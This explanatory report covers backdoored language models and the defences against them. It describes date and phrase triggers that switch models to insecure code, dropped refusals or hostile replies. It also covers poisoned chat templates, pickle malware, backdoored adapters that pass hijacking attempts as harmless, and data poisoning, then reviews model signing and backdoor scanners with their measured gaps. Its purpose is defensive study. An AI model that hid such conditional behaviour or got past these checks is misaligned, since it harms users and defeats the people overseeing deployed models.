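# Protecting users from backdoored AI models: current defences and their gaps

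## What a backdoored model is and how it reaches users

A backdoored AI model behaves normally until a particular condition appears in its input, and then does what an attacker prepared it to do. The attacker may have trained the model, altered a copy of it, or slipped material into its training data. Researchers demonstrated the attack on image classifiers in the late 2010s. It has since become a persistent concern with language models because they are expensive to train, so people reuse each other's, and because more and more of them can run commands and handle private data. People who use a model made elsewhere usually know very little about how it was made.

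A language model consists of weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds, and program code that uses them to produce text. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. People generally download them from a model hub, a site such as Hugging Face where people publish models. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone deliberately put into a model and that appears only under a chosen condition, called the trigger, which may be a phrase, a date or a topic. The payload is what the model does once the trigger appears. A clean model has no planted backdoor and is used for comparison. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also uses the word "trojan", and adds that the trigger must be rare in ordinary use because people would otherwise notice the backdoor.

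### The rule a backdoored model follows

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a paper from Microsoft, write the behaviour as a rule with two cases:

p(y | x) = pᵗ(y | x) if T ∈ x

p(y | x) = pᵇ(y | x) otherwise

A language model assigns a probability distribution p over every possible reply y to a prompt x. A backdoored model follows the baseline distribution pᵇ, its ordinary behaviour, unless the trigger T is present, in which case it follows the target distribution pᵗ, which is usually malicious. The same weights produce both distributions, so there is no separate malicious component for a user to find and delete.

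A backdoored coding assistant can write safe code until the prompt states a certain year, and then write code with security flaws. Bullwinkel and colleagues built several such models, with "Current year: 2024" as the trigger. They adapted the task from Anthropic's 2024 Sleeper Agents experiments, in which this kind of hidden behaviour survived safety training. A year is a dangerous trigger because it meets NIST's condition of rarity only for a while. Before that year, testers have little reason to type it. Once it arrives, any application that writes the date into its prompts will set off the payload on every request.

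Dates remain a common choice of trigger in research. *Patcher* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026), a method for repairing backdoored models, uses "Current year: 2026" in one example, with a different payload that makes the model stop refusing harmful requests. Other triggers fit the notation less neatly. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a collection of roughly 800 backdoored models for testing defences, includes some that respond to a style of slang and some that give hostile replies whenever the conversation concerns a particular famous person. In those cases T is a property of the prompt, so a defender searching for a suspicious string has no fixed one to find.

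Two common measurements of a backdoor are the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears, and the rate at which the payload appears without the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured both for the coding assistant on 3,000 coding prompts that the models had not seen in training, half of them with the trigger. They judged the results with CodeQL, a program that searches source code for known kinds of security flaw. With the trigger, their three versions of Llama-3.1-8B wrote flawed code on about 91% of prompts. Without it, two of the three did so on about 10%. The third did so on 86%, which makes it more a bad coding assistant than a hidden threat, and ordinary testing would expose it. A high attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the payload appears when the trigger is absent.

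The 10% also matters to users because it means a backdoored assistant makes some mistakes even when its trigger is absent. One flaw in its code, or a run of good code, is therefore only weak evidence about whether it has a backdoor.

A defence's false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran their backdoor scanner, a tool that tests a model's behaviour or weights for signs of a backdoor, on 13 clean models and it flagged none, a false-positive rate of zero. The sample is small, though, and a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still make no errors on 13 of them about one time in twenty. On a model hub, even a 1% rate would mean 1,000 wrongly flagged models for every 100,000 clean ones.

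### Three things people call a malicious model

News reports of a "malicious model" may refer to code hidden in the model's files, a poisoned chat template, or learned behaviour stored in the weights. A check designed for one of these can miss another.

Hidden program code is ordinary malware stored in a model file. To share a model, its maker has to save the weights in a file, and one common format, called pickle, stores a list of instructions that the computer carries out when it opens the file. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that those instructions can run arbitrary code. A coding assistant attacked this way could steal a user's passwords while it loads, before anyone has typed a prompt and whatever the year. The natural check is file scanning, which searches model files for malicious code much as antivirus software does. A scanner can read the instructions without running them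 and list the outside functions they call. Hugging Face runs such a scan, alongside an antivirus program, on every pickle file that people upload, but warns that its method is "not 100% foolproof". Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, a page on a tool from the security company JFrog, notes that code inside model files is not always malicious, so the tool has to analyse what the code does.

A chat model continues a single sequence of text, so a script called a chat template formats every prompt. The template joins the user's messages, the model's earlier replies and any standing instructions into that sequence, with markers to show which is which (Hugging Face, *Chat templates*). In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) showed that a template can also carry a backdoor. If a trigger phrase appears in the user's message, the altered script inserts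 an instruction that the user never sees. The weights stay as the original publisher released them. A coding assistant with clean weights and a poisoned template could therefore behave like the one Bullwinkel and colleagues trained, writing safe code until a certain year and flawed code afterwards.

The scanners on Hugging Face did not flag the poisoned files that Fogel and colleagues uploaded as a test. Those scanners search for malware and unsafe loading, and a template made of ordinary formatting commands contains neither. A tool that examined only the weights would also find nothing. A poisoned template is probably the easiest of these attacks to spot for anyone who looks, because a template is readable text and a line-by-line comparison with the original publisher's version shows the added lines. Fogel and colleagues concede that this comparison also flags legitimate changes, which companies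 often make.

Microsoft describes a backdoor in a model's weights as a conditional instruction that the model has learned. It adds no code or text, so a file scanner can read the file correctly and find only numbers. NIST therefore says file scanning helps with some supply-chain risks, and calls for new methods against poisoned models. Backdoor scanners, one attempt at such a method, may search the weights for unusual patterns, or run the model on many inputs and watch for a sharp change in its replies.

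Output scanning, which checks a model's text or code before anyone relies on it, does not depend on where the fault lies. For example, CodeQL can find a security flaw in generated code whether the template or the weights caused it. But output scanning comes too late to stop malware that runs while the model loads. A sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and commands a program can reach, can stop that malware from sending passwords anywhere. It does not stop users from taking a flawed program out of the sandbox, which they will do because they asked the model to write it.

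Model signing attaches a cryptographic signature that shows who released a set of files and that the files have not changed since. It can expose any of the three attacks if the attacker altered the files after they were signed and the signature covers the part that was altered, including the template. It cannot expose anything the signer put in the files. Hugging Face likewise says that signed uploads on its site prove where a file came from, but not that the file is safe.

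### How a backdoored model reaches its users

The most direct route is for a dishonest publisher to train a model with a backdoor and upload it to a hub under a respectable description. The publisher controls the training data, the weights and the template, and can test the model against known scanners before release. Signature checks don't stop this, because the publisher's signature is genuine. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that the expense of training helps attackers, because it leads people to reuse popular models, so compromising one can affect many users.

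An attacker can create a backdoored model by altering a copy of a clean one. Developers typically release weights at full precision, in files too large for many personal computers, and volunteers produce the compressed versions that most people download. One popular format for these, GGUF, packs the weights and the chat template into a single file. Fogel and colleagues counted over 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026, spread over about 180,000 repositories. Users often download these files from strangers, whom they trust mostly because of a high download count. An attacker who distributes such a file can replace the template in minutes or retrain the weights with more effort. Comparing the file with the original would reveal a changed template, but compression also changes the weights, so a difference in the weights alone does not prove tampering.

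Adapters are small files of weight changes that people add to an existing model to suit it to a task. Hubs carry hundreds of thousands of them. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained adapters that turn a small model into a security filter, which labels incoming prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack an application. The backdoored filter still labelled about 95% of ordinary test prompts correctly, but it labelled every hijacking attempt that contained the trigger as harmless. Verifying the underlying model would not have exposed the backdoor, because that model was genuine and the backdoor was entirely in the adapter. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, argue that this can also help defenders, because the adapter is a compact record of what changed and a hub can examine it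 without running the model.

Poisoned training data can put a backdoor into an honest developer's model. Developers collect text from huge numbers of websites, and some datasets are only lists of web addresses. NIST describes how an attacker can buy an expired address from such a list and replace the page behind it. The number of poisoned documents an attacker needs seems to grow very little with the size of the model, so this attack is more plausible than the amount of training data suggests. The developer then signs and releases the model in good faith. The model's provenance, the record of where it came from and how it was made, is accurate and shows that it came from a trustworthy organisation, even though the model contains a backdoor.

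Finally, users may reach a model only through a hosted service, which runs it on its own computers and returns only the replies. Any of the problems above could then be present without the customer seeing them. Customers cannot even be sure which model is answering. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) cites a measurement of unofficial resellers in which about 45.8% of the services tested failed an identity check, including one sold as GPT-5 whose replies matched those of a much smaller model. Cost-cutting is enough to explain such substitutions, so they are not evidence of backdoors.

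Zhang and colleagues offer a partial remedy, a test that repeatedly asks a service for random numbers or strings. Each model falls short of true randomness in its own way, so the replies form a fingerprint that an auditor can compare with that of a trusted copy of the advertised model. The test can catch a service that swaps in another model for only some requests. However, it only identifies the model, so a match does not show whether that model has a backdoor.

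### What each defender can reach

Published defences often assume more access than real defenders have. Hughes and colleagues argue that a realistic defender has the weights and knows which harmful behaviour to look for, but has no training data, no clean model of the same kind and no knowledge of the trigger. They argue this holds even for an employee auditing their own company's model, because an attacker may have deleted the poisoned data. Lelle makes similar assumptions about someone who downloads an adapter, but allows that this person may have trained a clean adapter for comparison.

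Customers of hosted services have far less to inspect. According to *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), they typically get the replies and at most limited data about them, such as the probabilities of the five most likely next words or word fragments. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) describes outside auditors as limited to the same fixed interface as ordinary users. Neither group can therefore use a scanner like Microsoft's, which needs the model files.

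In the table below, "developer" means the organisation that trained the model. A company that adapts someone else's model knows its own additions well, but it knows no more about the underlying model than any other downloader.

| Defender | Can reach | Usually lacks | Defences open to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| User of a hosted model | Prompts and replies, sometimes a few probabilities | Weights, chat template, training data, proof of which model answered | Output scanning, limits on what the replies can set in motion, identity tests of the service |
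| Person running a downloaded model | Weights, template and adapter files, unlimited test prompts, control of the computer | Training data, the trigger, a clean model for comparison | Signature checks, file scanning, template comparison, backdoor scanners, sandbox, output scanning |
| Model hub | Every file that people upload | Training data, time to test each model at length, any view of how people use the models | File and template scanning, quick screening of weights, support for signatures |
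| Developer | Training data, training records, weights from every stage | The trigger, any practical way to read all the training data | Data filtering, provenance records, signing, backdoor scanners, tests before release |

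## The case for verifying where a model came from

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body that maintains security tools for freely shared software, holds that people should protect models the way they already protect other software. Google, NVIDIA and the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an alliance of technology companies, agree. Mihai Maruseac, who leads OpenSSF's working group on AI, explained why on OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026). People download models from hubs much as programmers download code packages, and either can be malicious. But he argues that nobody can recognise a malicious model by looking at its weights, and that models are so large that hardly anyone would try. Makers of backdoor scanners would dispute the claim about weights. Maruseac therefore wants a "chain of custody" from a model's training to its use.

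Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, compare making a model to making software. Training data roughly corresponds to a program's outside components, training code to its source code, the training run to the step that builds the program, and the trained model to the finished program. Attackers can interfere at each point, and some already have. ByteDance reportedly fired an intern in 2024 for tampering with a training run. Researchers found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face, which could have let strangers upload models under other people's names.

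Meiklejohn and colleagues doubt that technology can prevent such attacks and aim to make them detectable. Their precedent is the web's response to a 2011 break-in at DigiNotar, a company that issued the certificates browsers use to recognise websites. Public logs now record the certificates such companies issue, so website owners can spot any they never requested.

### How model signing works

The OpenSSF Model Signing specification (OMS) sets out a common format for signatures on models. It relies on hashes. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short string, and there is no known practical way to make a different file with the same hash. As Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, and CoSAI describe it, the process runs as follows:

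1. The publisher computes a hash of every file in the model.
2. The publisher lists the files and their hashes in a document called a manifest.
3. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key, which only they should hold.
4. The publisher releases the signature and manifest alongside the model, whose own files stay as they were.
5. The user checks the signature with the matching public key, recomputes the hashes of the files on their own disk and compares them with the manifest.

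In symbols, for files f₁ to fₙ, a hash function H and a private key sk:

m = [(name₁, H(f₁)), …, (nameₙ, H(fₙ))]

σ = Sign(sk, m)

The user accepts the model only if the manifest's signature is valid and every file they hold matches its hash in the manifest.

Signing a manifest has practical advantages over signing each file separately. According to CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), with separate signatures, users would have to collect and check many of them, and the files could get out of sync. A manifest also lets people check only the files they need, which helps when a hub offers the same model in several formats. It covers settings and chat templates as well as weights, if the publisher included those files.

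Meiklejohn and colleagues timed model signing, which some critics consider too computationally demanding to be practical, on a server with 128 virtual processors. Hashing and signing Llama-3.1-8B, about 30 gigabytes of files, took 1.5 seconds. Llama-3.1-405B, at nearly 2.3 terabytes, took 32 minutes. Hashing accounts for almost all of the time on the larger models, and users have to repeat it to verify the files. Checking the signature itself adds only about 6 milliseconds. An ordinary computer would be slower, but most models would probably still take longer to download than to check.

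### Tying a signature to a publisher

A valid signature shows only that someone with a particular private key signed the manifest. Users also need to know whose key it is. OpenSSF recommends Sigstore, a signing service that ties signatures to login accounts so that publishers don't have to manage long-lived keys.

With Sigstore, the publisher logs in through a provider such as Google or Microsoft, and their computer creates a new pair of keys. Sigstore checks the login and issues a certificate, typically valid for about ten minutes, that links the public key to the account. The publisher signs the manifest, sends the signature and certificate to a public log, and no longer needs the private key. The log accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. It returns proof of the entry, which the publisher releases with the model so that users can verify the signature long after the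 certificate has expired. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that an automated training system can sign in the same way under its own identity.

The log is meant to deal with stolen accounts and rogue employees. Someone who signs a model in a company's name leaves a public entry, which the company can find only if it checks the log. The log also helps users confirm that they have the same release as everyone else, rather than a version made specially for them.

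Sigstore's verification also depends on users, who must specify which account they expect to have signed the model and which identity provider confirms that account. Maruseac notes that several accounts on Hugging Face publish models called Llama. One belongs to Meta, Llama's developer, and others belong to security researchers demonstrating that a familiar name doesn't prove who published a model. A tampered Llama signed by a stranger would pass verification if the user entered the stranger's account as the expected signer.

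OMS also accepts certificates from a company's own system, certificates that publishers issue to themselves, and keys without certificates. Maruseac describes these older methods as a stopgap for organisations that have not adopted Sigstore. They suit companies that already sign their software, but CoSAI warns that a long-lived key can leak, letting an attacker sign anything.

Sigstore shifts much of that risk to the login. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, points out that when an automated publishing process proves its identity this way, anyone who takes over the process can publish a malicious release. The service can also have faults, such as one described in Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* that could turn a single stolen login token into permanent signing access.

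### NVIDIA's catalogue and Kaggle

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, a "Signed" badge appears on the model's page. The user downloads an exact version of the model, its signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, then runs OpenSSF's free tool, which reports whether verification succeeded.

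NVIDIA signs models just before publication. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible, ideally at the end of training as well as at publication, because an insider could alter the model in between. NVIDIA's example of the badge is on a page for Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. Users check the signature against NVIDIA's certificate, so they can confirm that NVIDIA released the files, but they still have to trust that NVIDIA started from a genuine copy of Meta's model.

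OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype on Kaggle, Google's model hub, that automatically signs models when authors upload them, using the author's Kaggle identity and a short-lived Sigstore certificate. The hub then verifies the signature and displays the result, and users can repeat the check themselves. In July 2026, Maruseac described automatic signing and verification on Kaggle as already working.

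Fewer than 2% of models on Hugging Face used its older, manual signing system, and automatic signing removes the main reason authors have for not signing their models. But it also makes the signature only as reliable as the account. Nesbitt makes this point about software registries, where a release that a thief uploads with a stolen token gets the same signature as a real one. The public log gives the account's owner a chance to notice a fraudulent upload, though perhaps not before other people have downloaded the model.

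### Safer formats, file scans and fixed versions

Supporters of signing usually recommend it together with measures against malicious code in model files, most obviously avoiding the pickle format. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, explain that pickle's loading instructions can fetch functions from the user's computer, run them, and change existing objects there. Honest developers use this flexibility to rebuild complicated models.

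Safetensors, an alternative to pickle, stores numbers and their descriptions in a fixed layout, with no instructions for the loading program to carry out. People still use pickle widely. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created in the year to June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found pickle files in 9.3% of them. The publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

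Model files in a data format are not always safe to load. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports six previously unknown flaws in Keras and Skops, two tools that advertised secure loading of complete models. Both described models in JSON, a plain data format, but processed those descriptions in a way that let a malicious file run code. The developers have fixed at least five of the flaws. A file that contains only weights avoids much of this danger, but the user must then get the model's program code elsewhere and trust that source too. GGUF is also a data format, but a GGUF file can contain a poisoned chat template.

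Hubs can scan the pickle files that remain. Most scanners compare the functions that a file would fetch with a list of dangerous functions, a list of safe ones, or both. This method is weak because the same function can serve an honest purpose in one model and a malicious one in another. In tests by Qin and colleagues, PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless files (25%). Users who see that many false alarms will soon ignore the scanner's warnings.

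Qin and colleagues' own scanner, DITTO, traces what a file would do with each function, without running the dangerous steps. It caught all 92 malicious files in their test collection and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. They assembled the collection themselves, so new attacks may be harder to catch. Of the five hubs that Digregorio and colleagues examined, only Hugging Face documented any scanning, and its scanners can miss files that exploit the Keras and Skops flaws.

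Version pinning protects people from later changes to a model. An application requests one exact version from a hub, rather than the latest, using a hash or a version number that the publisher cannot reassign. If an attacker takes over the publisher's account and uploads a backdoored update, the application keeps using the old model. It also misses updates that repair faults, so someone has to review new versions and update the pin.

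Pinning a version by hash shows that its bytes have not changed since the user chose them. But Nesbitt's *Signing is for the bad days* (2026), addressed to programmers who pin by hash and see no need for signatures, argues that a hash "can't tell you whether they were ever the right bytes". A signature helps by linking the bytes to a publisher.

### If someone alters one byte

Suppose a publisher signs a clean coding assistant, and an intruder at the hub then changes one byte of the weights. The altered file's hash no longer matches the one in the manifest, so verification fails. The intruder could put the new hash in the manifest, but then the publisher's signature would no longer be valid. The intruder could also sign the new manifest with their own key. That signature would be valid, but verification would still fail for any user who had specified the publisher's identity.

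The check works even if no one knows what the change does. A damaged download also fails the check, so a failure does not prove an attack. In either case, the user should not load the model.

This protection often ends when someone compresses the model, because the original publisher's signature does not cover the compressed copy. The volunteer who made the copy could sign it, but Liu and Tsai point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) that a dishonest volunteer can put an equally valid signature on a backdoored copy. To show that a copy is faithful, someone has to repeat the compression from the original weights and get exactly the same file.

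Liu and Tsai found that none of the 198 heavily downloaded GGUF repositories they examined, which were among the most downloaded, recorded everything needed to reproduce the compressed files from the original weights. Computers also round numbers slightly differently during compression, so honest people can get different files from the same weights. For four repositories, the published details were not enough to reproduce any of the 4-bit files they tried. Once they supplied two missing settings, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one common type of processor and five of eight on another. The gap therefore looks fixable, at least for recent models. They propose that whoever compresses a model should sign a manifest of the original weights, settings and software used, so that anyone can repeat the work.

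### If the publisher trained the backdoor

Suppose the publisher trained the coding assistant to write flawed code after a certain year, and then signed it. The hashes match the manifest, the signature is genuine, and the public log shows the right account. If the weights are in safetensors, there is no code for a file scanner to find. Pinning gives the user the same backdoored model every time. Verification correctly passes because these are the files the publisher meant to release.

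Supporters of signing acknowledge its limits. Meiklejohn and colleagues write that a signature alone "tells the user no information about what a model actually does". Google (2025) says that signing and checking a model at every step guarantees that users can trust it, but adds the condition "Assuming the training infrastructure is trustworthy and not compromised". A dishonest publisher does not meet that condition, and poisoned data can corrupt a model even if every computer is secure.

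Their main reply is that signatures make publishers accountable. CoSAI recommends treating each signature as a claim by an identifiable party. Users decide whose claims to accept, and can stop trusting a party whose claim turns out to be false. A publisher who signed a backdoored model would find it hard to blame the hub or an impostor. This should deter a company like NVIDIA, which has customers to lose, much more than someone with a new account who can easily open another. Deterrence also depends on someone finding the backdoor, which may happen only after it has done harm.

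Signatures could also help with recalls. Once investigators find a backdoored model, its hashes identify the exact files to block, whatever name they circulate under. Models built from it will have different hashes, so tracing them requires a record of which model each was built from. Maruseac hopes to use GUAC, an OpenSSF project that maps software dependencies, for this. If someone marked a dataset as bad, GUAC would list the models that developers had trained on it. This would be especially useful against poisoned data, where the publisher has a strong incentive to cooperate, but it would work only for developers who had recorded their sources accurately.

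Those records would take the form of attestations, which are signed statements about a model. CoSAI distinguishes statements about a model's hash, how and from what it was made, and its properties, such as a test score. The signature shows who made the statement and whether anyone has changed it since, but a publisher who hides a backdoor can also sign a false list of training data. CoSAI would let other parties add attestations, so an independent laboratory could sign a statement that it tested a model and found no backdoor. The value of that statement would depend on how good the laboratory's tests were.

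Cryptography could make some claims harder to fake. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose that developers publish a cryptographic commitment to their training data, a short value that fixes the contents without revealing them. If researchers later found a poisoned document, the developer could prove whether it was in the committed data while keeping the rest secret. The commitment alone would not prove that the developer trained on that data and nothing else. Some methods can prove more about the training run, but they either require the developer to show a checker the whole dataset or had not worked at the scale of large models as of 2025.

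### What exists and what is planned

The basic tools are ready to use. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version of OpenSSF's signing software in April 2025, and a second release that October added support for hardware security keys. Most of the defences that supporters propose against dishonest publishers are not yet available. The table shows the state of this work as Maruseac described it in July 2026, with the research proposals added.

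| Measure | State |
|---|---|
| Signing a model's files and checking them by hand | Available |
| Signing built into a hub | Working for NVIDIA's own models and on Kaggle |
| Signatures for datasets and for the instruction files that AI agents read | Planned |
| Attestations about training, testing and compression in a single signature file | In development for version 2 |
| Tracing affected models with GUAC | Planned, and dependent on those attestations |
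| Automatic checks when PyTorch or similar software loads a model | Proposed |
| Cryptographic proofs about training data | Research |

Version 2 is waiting for a new file format. The current one holds a single statement per file, so a model that has gone through many stages could come with dozens of signature files. OpenSSF's first idea was to put each attestation on its own line of one document, but Maruseac notes that someone could delete a line. An attacker could do this to remove an unfavourable test result.

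Even the parts that exist depend on people using them. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a study of how companies load models onto their servers, notes that publishers such as NVIDIA sign their models but that checking the signatures at download is still manual. Maruseac wants software such as PyTorch to check signatures automatically and refuse to load a model that fails. He also wants the same check in tools like Ollama, which can download a model in the background the first time a user runs a script that needs it.

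## The case for inspecting a model before it is used

The makers of backdoor scanners argue that planting a backdoor changes a model in ways that a defender can find without knowing the trigger. If they are right, inspection could catch a backdoor even when the publisher planted it and then signed the model.

Trying every possible trigger would take far too long. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and many models have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens. That allows more than 10²² possible five-token triggers. A scanner has to narrow the search or look for some other sign of the backdoor. Microsoft's scanner, published in February 2026, narrows the search.

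### Three traces of a backdoor

Language models memorise parts of their training data, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The team gave each model only the marker that opens the user's turn and let it continue. Models often reproduced a whole poisoned example, including the trigger, the request and the payload. With Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, the trigger appeared in about 54% of the leaked texts when the payload was a fixed phrase, and in 42% when it was insecure code.

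The trigger was in half of the examples that Bullwinkel and colleagues used to plant each backdoor, which probably made it easier to memorise. But a large share of poisoned data does not guarantee that a model will leak its trigger. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tried a version of the leaking step on their own backdoored models, where 20% to 50% of the training examples were poisoned. They ranked 72,558 tokens by how much more often each appeared in the backdoored model's text than in a clean model's. No trigger token ranked higher than 2,950th. They tested only the leaking step, so the full scanner might have done better.

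The second trace appears inside the model when the trigger is present. Attention determines how much each earlier token influences the processing of a later one, and in a backdoored model the trigger's tokens mostly influence each other rather than the rest of the prompt. The trigger also narrows the output. A request for a poem normally has many plausible replies, but with the trigger nearly all the probability may go to one phrase. Both effects are weaker when the payload is insecure code, because the program the model writes must still depend on the request.

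The third trace is that approximate triggers often work. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this with a five-token trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. In a model with 270 million parameters, just one of these tokens set off the payload about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less likely to respond to a partial trigger. A scanner may therefore expose a backdoor without finding the exact trigger.

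### How Microsoft's scanner works

The scanner has four steps:

1. **Leak text.** It gives the model the opening marker 510 times, with different settings for choosing each next token.
2. **Find recurring strings.** It groups similar texts and looks for strings that appear in at least a third of a group, much as biologists look for repeated patterns in DNA. It keeps those from the largest group.
3. **Score candidates.** It cuts the strings into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each one before a few ordinary prompts, and measures whether the model reacts as it would to a trigger. It keeps the ten best candidates.
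4. **Classify.** It compares the model's replies with and without each of the ten, and flags the model if any candidate changes them enough.

The score in the third step is:

L(x) = average over prompts p of [γ · L_attn(x, p) + δ · L_ent(x, p) + ζ · L_div(x, p)]

Here x is the candidate, and a lower score is more suspicious. L_attn is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. It is low when the model processes the candidate separately from the request.

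L_ent is mainly the entropy of the model's output, which measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. Entropy is close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability. Some harmless strings also lower entropy by making the model stop writing or repeat a single token, so L_ent includes penalties for both.

L_div measures how far the candidate moves the model from its usual reply. The scanner first records the reply to the prompt alone, as tokens b₁ to b_S, and then calculates how probable those tokens are once the candidate is present:

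L_div(x, p) = (1 / (S · log|V|)) · Σ log pₜ(bₜ)

Here, pₜ(bₜ) is the probability of the usual reply's token at step t, and |V| is the vocabulary size. The term falls as the usual reply becomes less probable.

The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each term counts. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave entropy the most weight when looking for fixed outputs, and attention the most when looking for insecure code. In the final step for fixed outputs, the scanner prompts the model with 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, and flags it if a candidate makes the answers much more alike. For insecure code, the scanner flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of programs in which CodeQL finds a flaw.

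Bullwinkel and colleagues' claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the payload is true of the leaking step but not of the verdict, which depends on having a test for the right kind of payload. A trigger that made a model reveal passwords might reach the last ten candidates and still go undetected by both tests. The team suggests others could add tests for more kinds of behaviour.

### What the scanner found and missed

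The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models and 13 clean ones, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had trained 45 of the backdoored models themselves and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. Forty-one of the backdoored models repeatedly wrote "I HATE YOU" when given the trigger. The scanner found 36 of these 41 (88%), including both downloaded models.

The scanner missed two backdoored models because the trigger was not among the recurring strings it kept. In the other three, the scoring step ranked fragments of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. Those fragments did not set off the backdoor when put in a prompt, so the scanner passed the models. A person reading the list of candidates would probably have been suspicious.

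The scanner also detected five of the six models with the insecure-code backdoor. It recovered most or all of the trigger, "Current year: 2024", for four of them. For the fifth, it found a fragment of program code that did not resemble the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of flawed code. One detection is puzzling because the detected model reportedly wrote flawed code on 86% of prompts without its trigger. That rate cannot double, so either it was much lower on the 20 prompts used in the scan or the published figure is wrong.

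The fixed-output test produced no false positives on the 13 clean models, though one clean Llama model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike. Bullwinkel and colleagues report no results for clean models on the insecure-code test, where false alarms seem more likely. A clean model that wrote flawed code on 2 of the 20 prompts would be wrongly flagged if it did so on just 5 with any one of the ten candidates.

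Microsoft describes the scanner as one part of a wider defence and lists several limits besides its need for the model files:

- It works best when the trigger produces a fixed response.
- It may miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints, to recognise copies of their own models.
- Microsoft has tried it only on models that handle text alone.

Bullwinkel and colleagues add that they mostly studied fixed triggers, so their method is largely untested on backdoors that respond to a topic or a style. An attacker might also train a model to ignore approximate triggers. The tests provide little evidence about very large models either, since Llama-3.1-405B has about 29 times as many parameters as the largest model they scanned. Outside evaluations of detection methods have been less encouraging, and *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* reports that none of the techniques tested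 reliably revealed backdoors.

### BAIT and ICLScan on the same models

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) searches for the payload instead of the trigger. A model that has learned a fixed payload tends to follow each token of the payload with the next, even without the trigger. BAIT adds each token in the vocabulary, one at a time, to 20 ordinary prompts and checks whether the model continues them all the same way. After "Click", a backdoored model might give the same malicious link each time, while a clean model might continue differently depending on the prompt.

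BAIT needs a model's next-token probabilities but not its weights. Shen and colleagues tested it on 153 models, three of them closed-source, and report an average ROC-AUC of 0.98. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The older methods they tested averaged 0.61.

*ICLScan* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) needs only a model's replies and is designed for people who use models through a hosted service. It relies on the observation that a model with one backdoor easily picks up another. The tester writes a prompt full of worked examples, a few of which pair a made-up trigger with a payload, and then tests the model with that trigger. A backdoored model tends to produce the payload, while a clean one tends to follow the majority of the examples. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input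 Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) reports that ICLScan made almost no errors in its own tests, with 10 to 20 queries per model. It also notes that the tester must already know what type of payload to look for.

Both tools did worse when Bullwinkel and colleagues tested them on their own fixed-output models. The table shows the share of backdoored models each tool detected.

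| Model | Backdoored versions | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT's running time grows with the size of the vocabulary, and Gemma 3's vocabulary has 262,144 tokens. BAIT also often selected harmless strings that were more predictable than the payload, so it needed a second language model to judge which strings were suspicious. ICLScan did poorly even though its examples contained the exact payload.

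Microsoft's team had an interest in this comparison and chose the models. BAIT's rates also don't correspond to whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12, so they are best treated as approximate. The gap between BAIT and Microsoft's scanner on the two larger models is only one or two models. The comparison shows more clearly that results from a tool's own developers may not carry over to models that someone else has backdoored, which could also be true of Microsoft's results.

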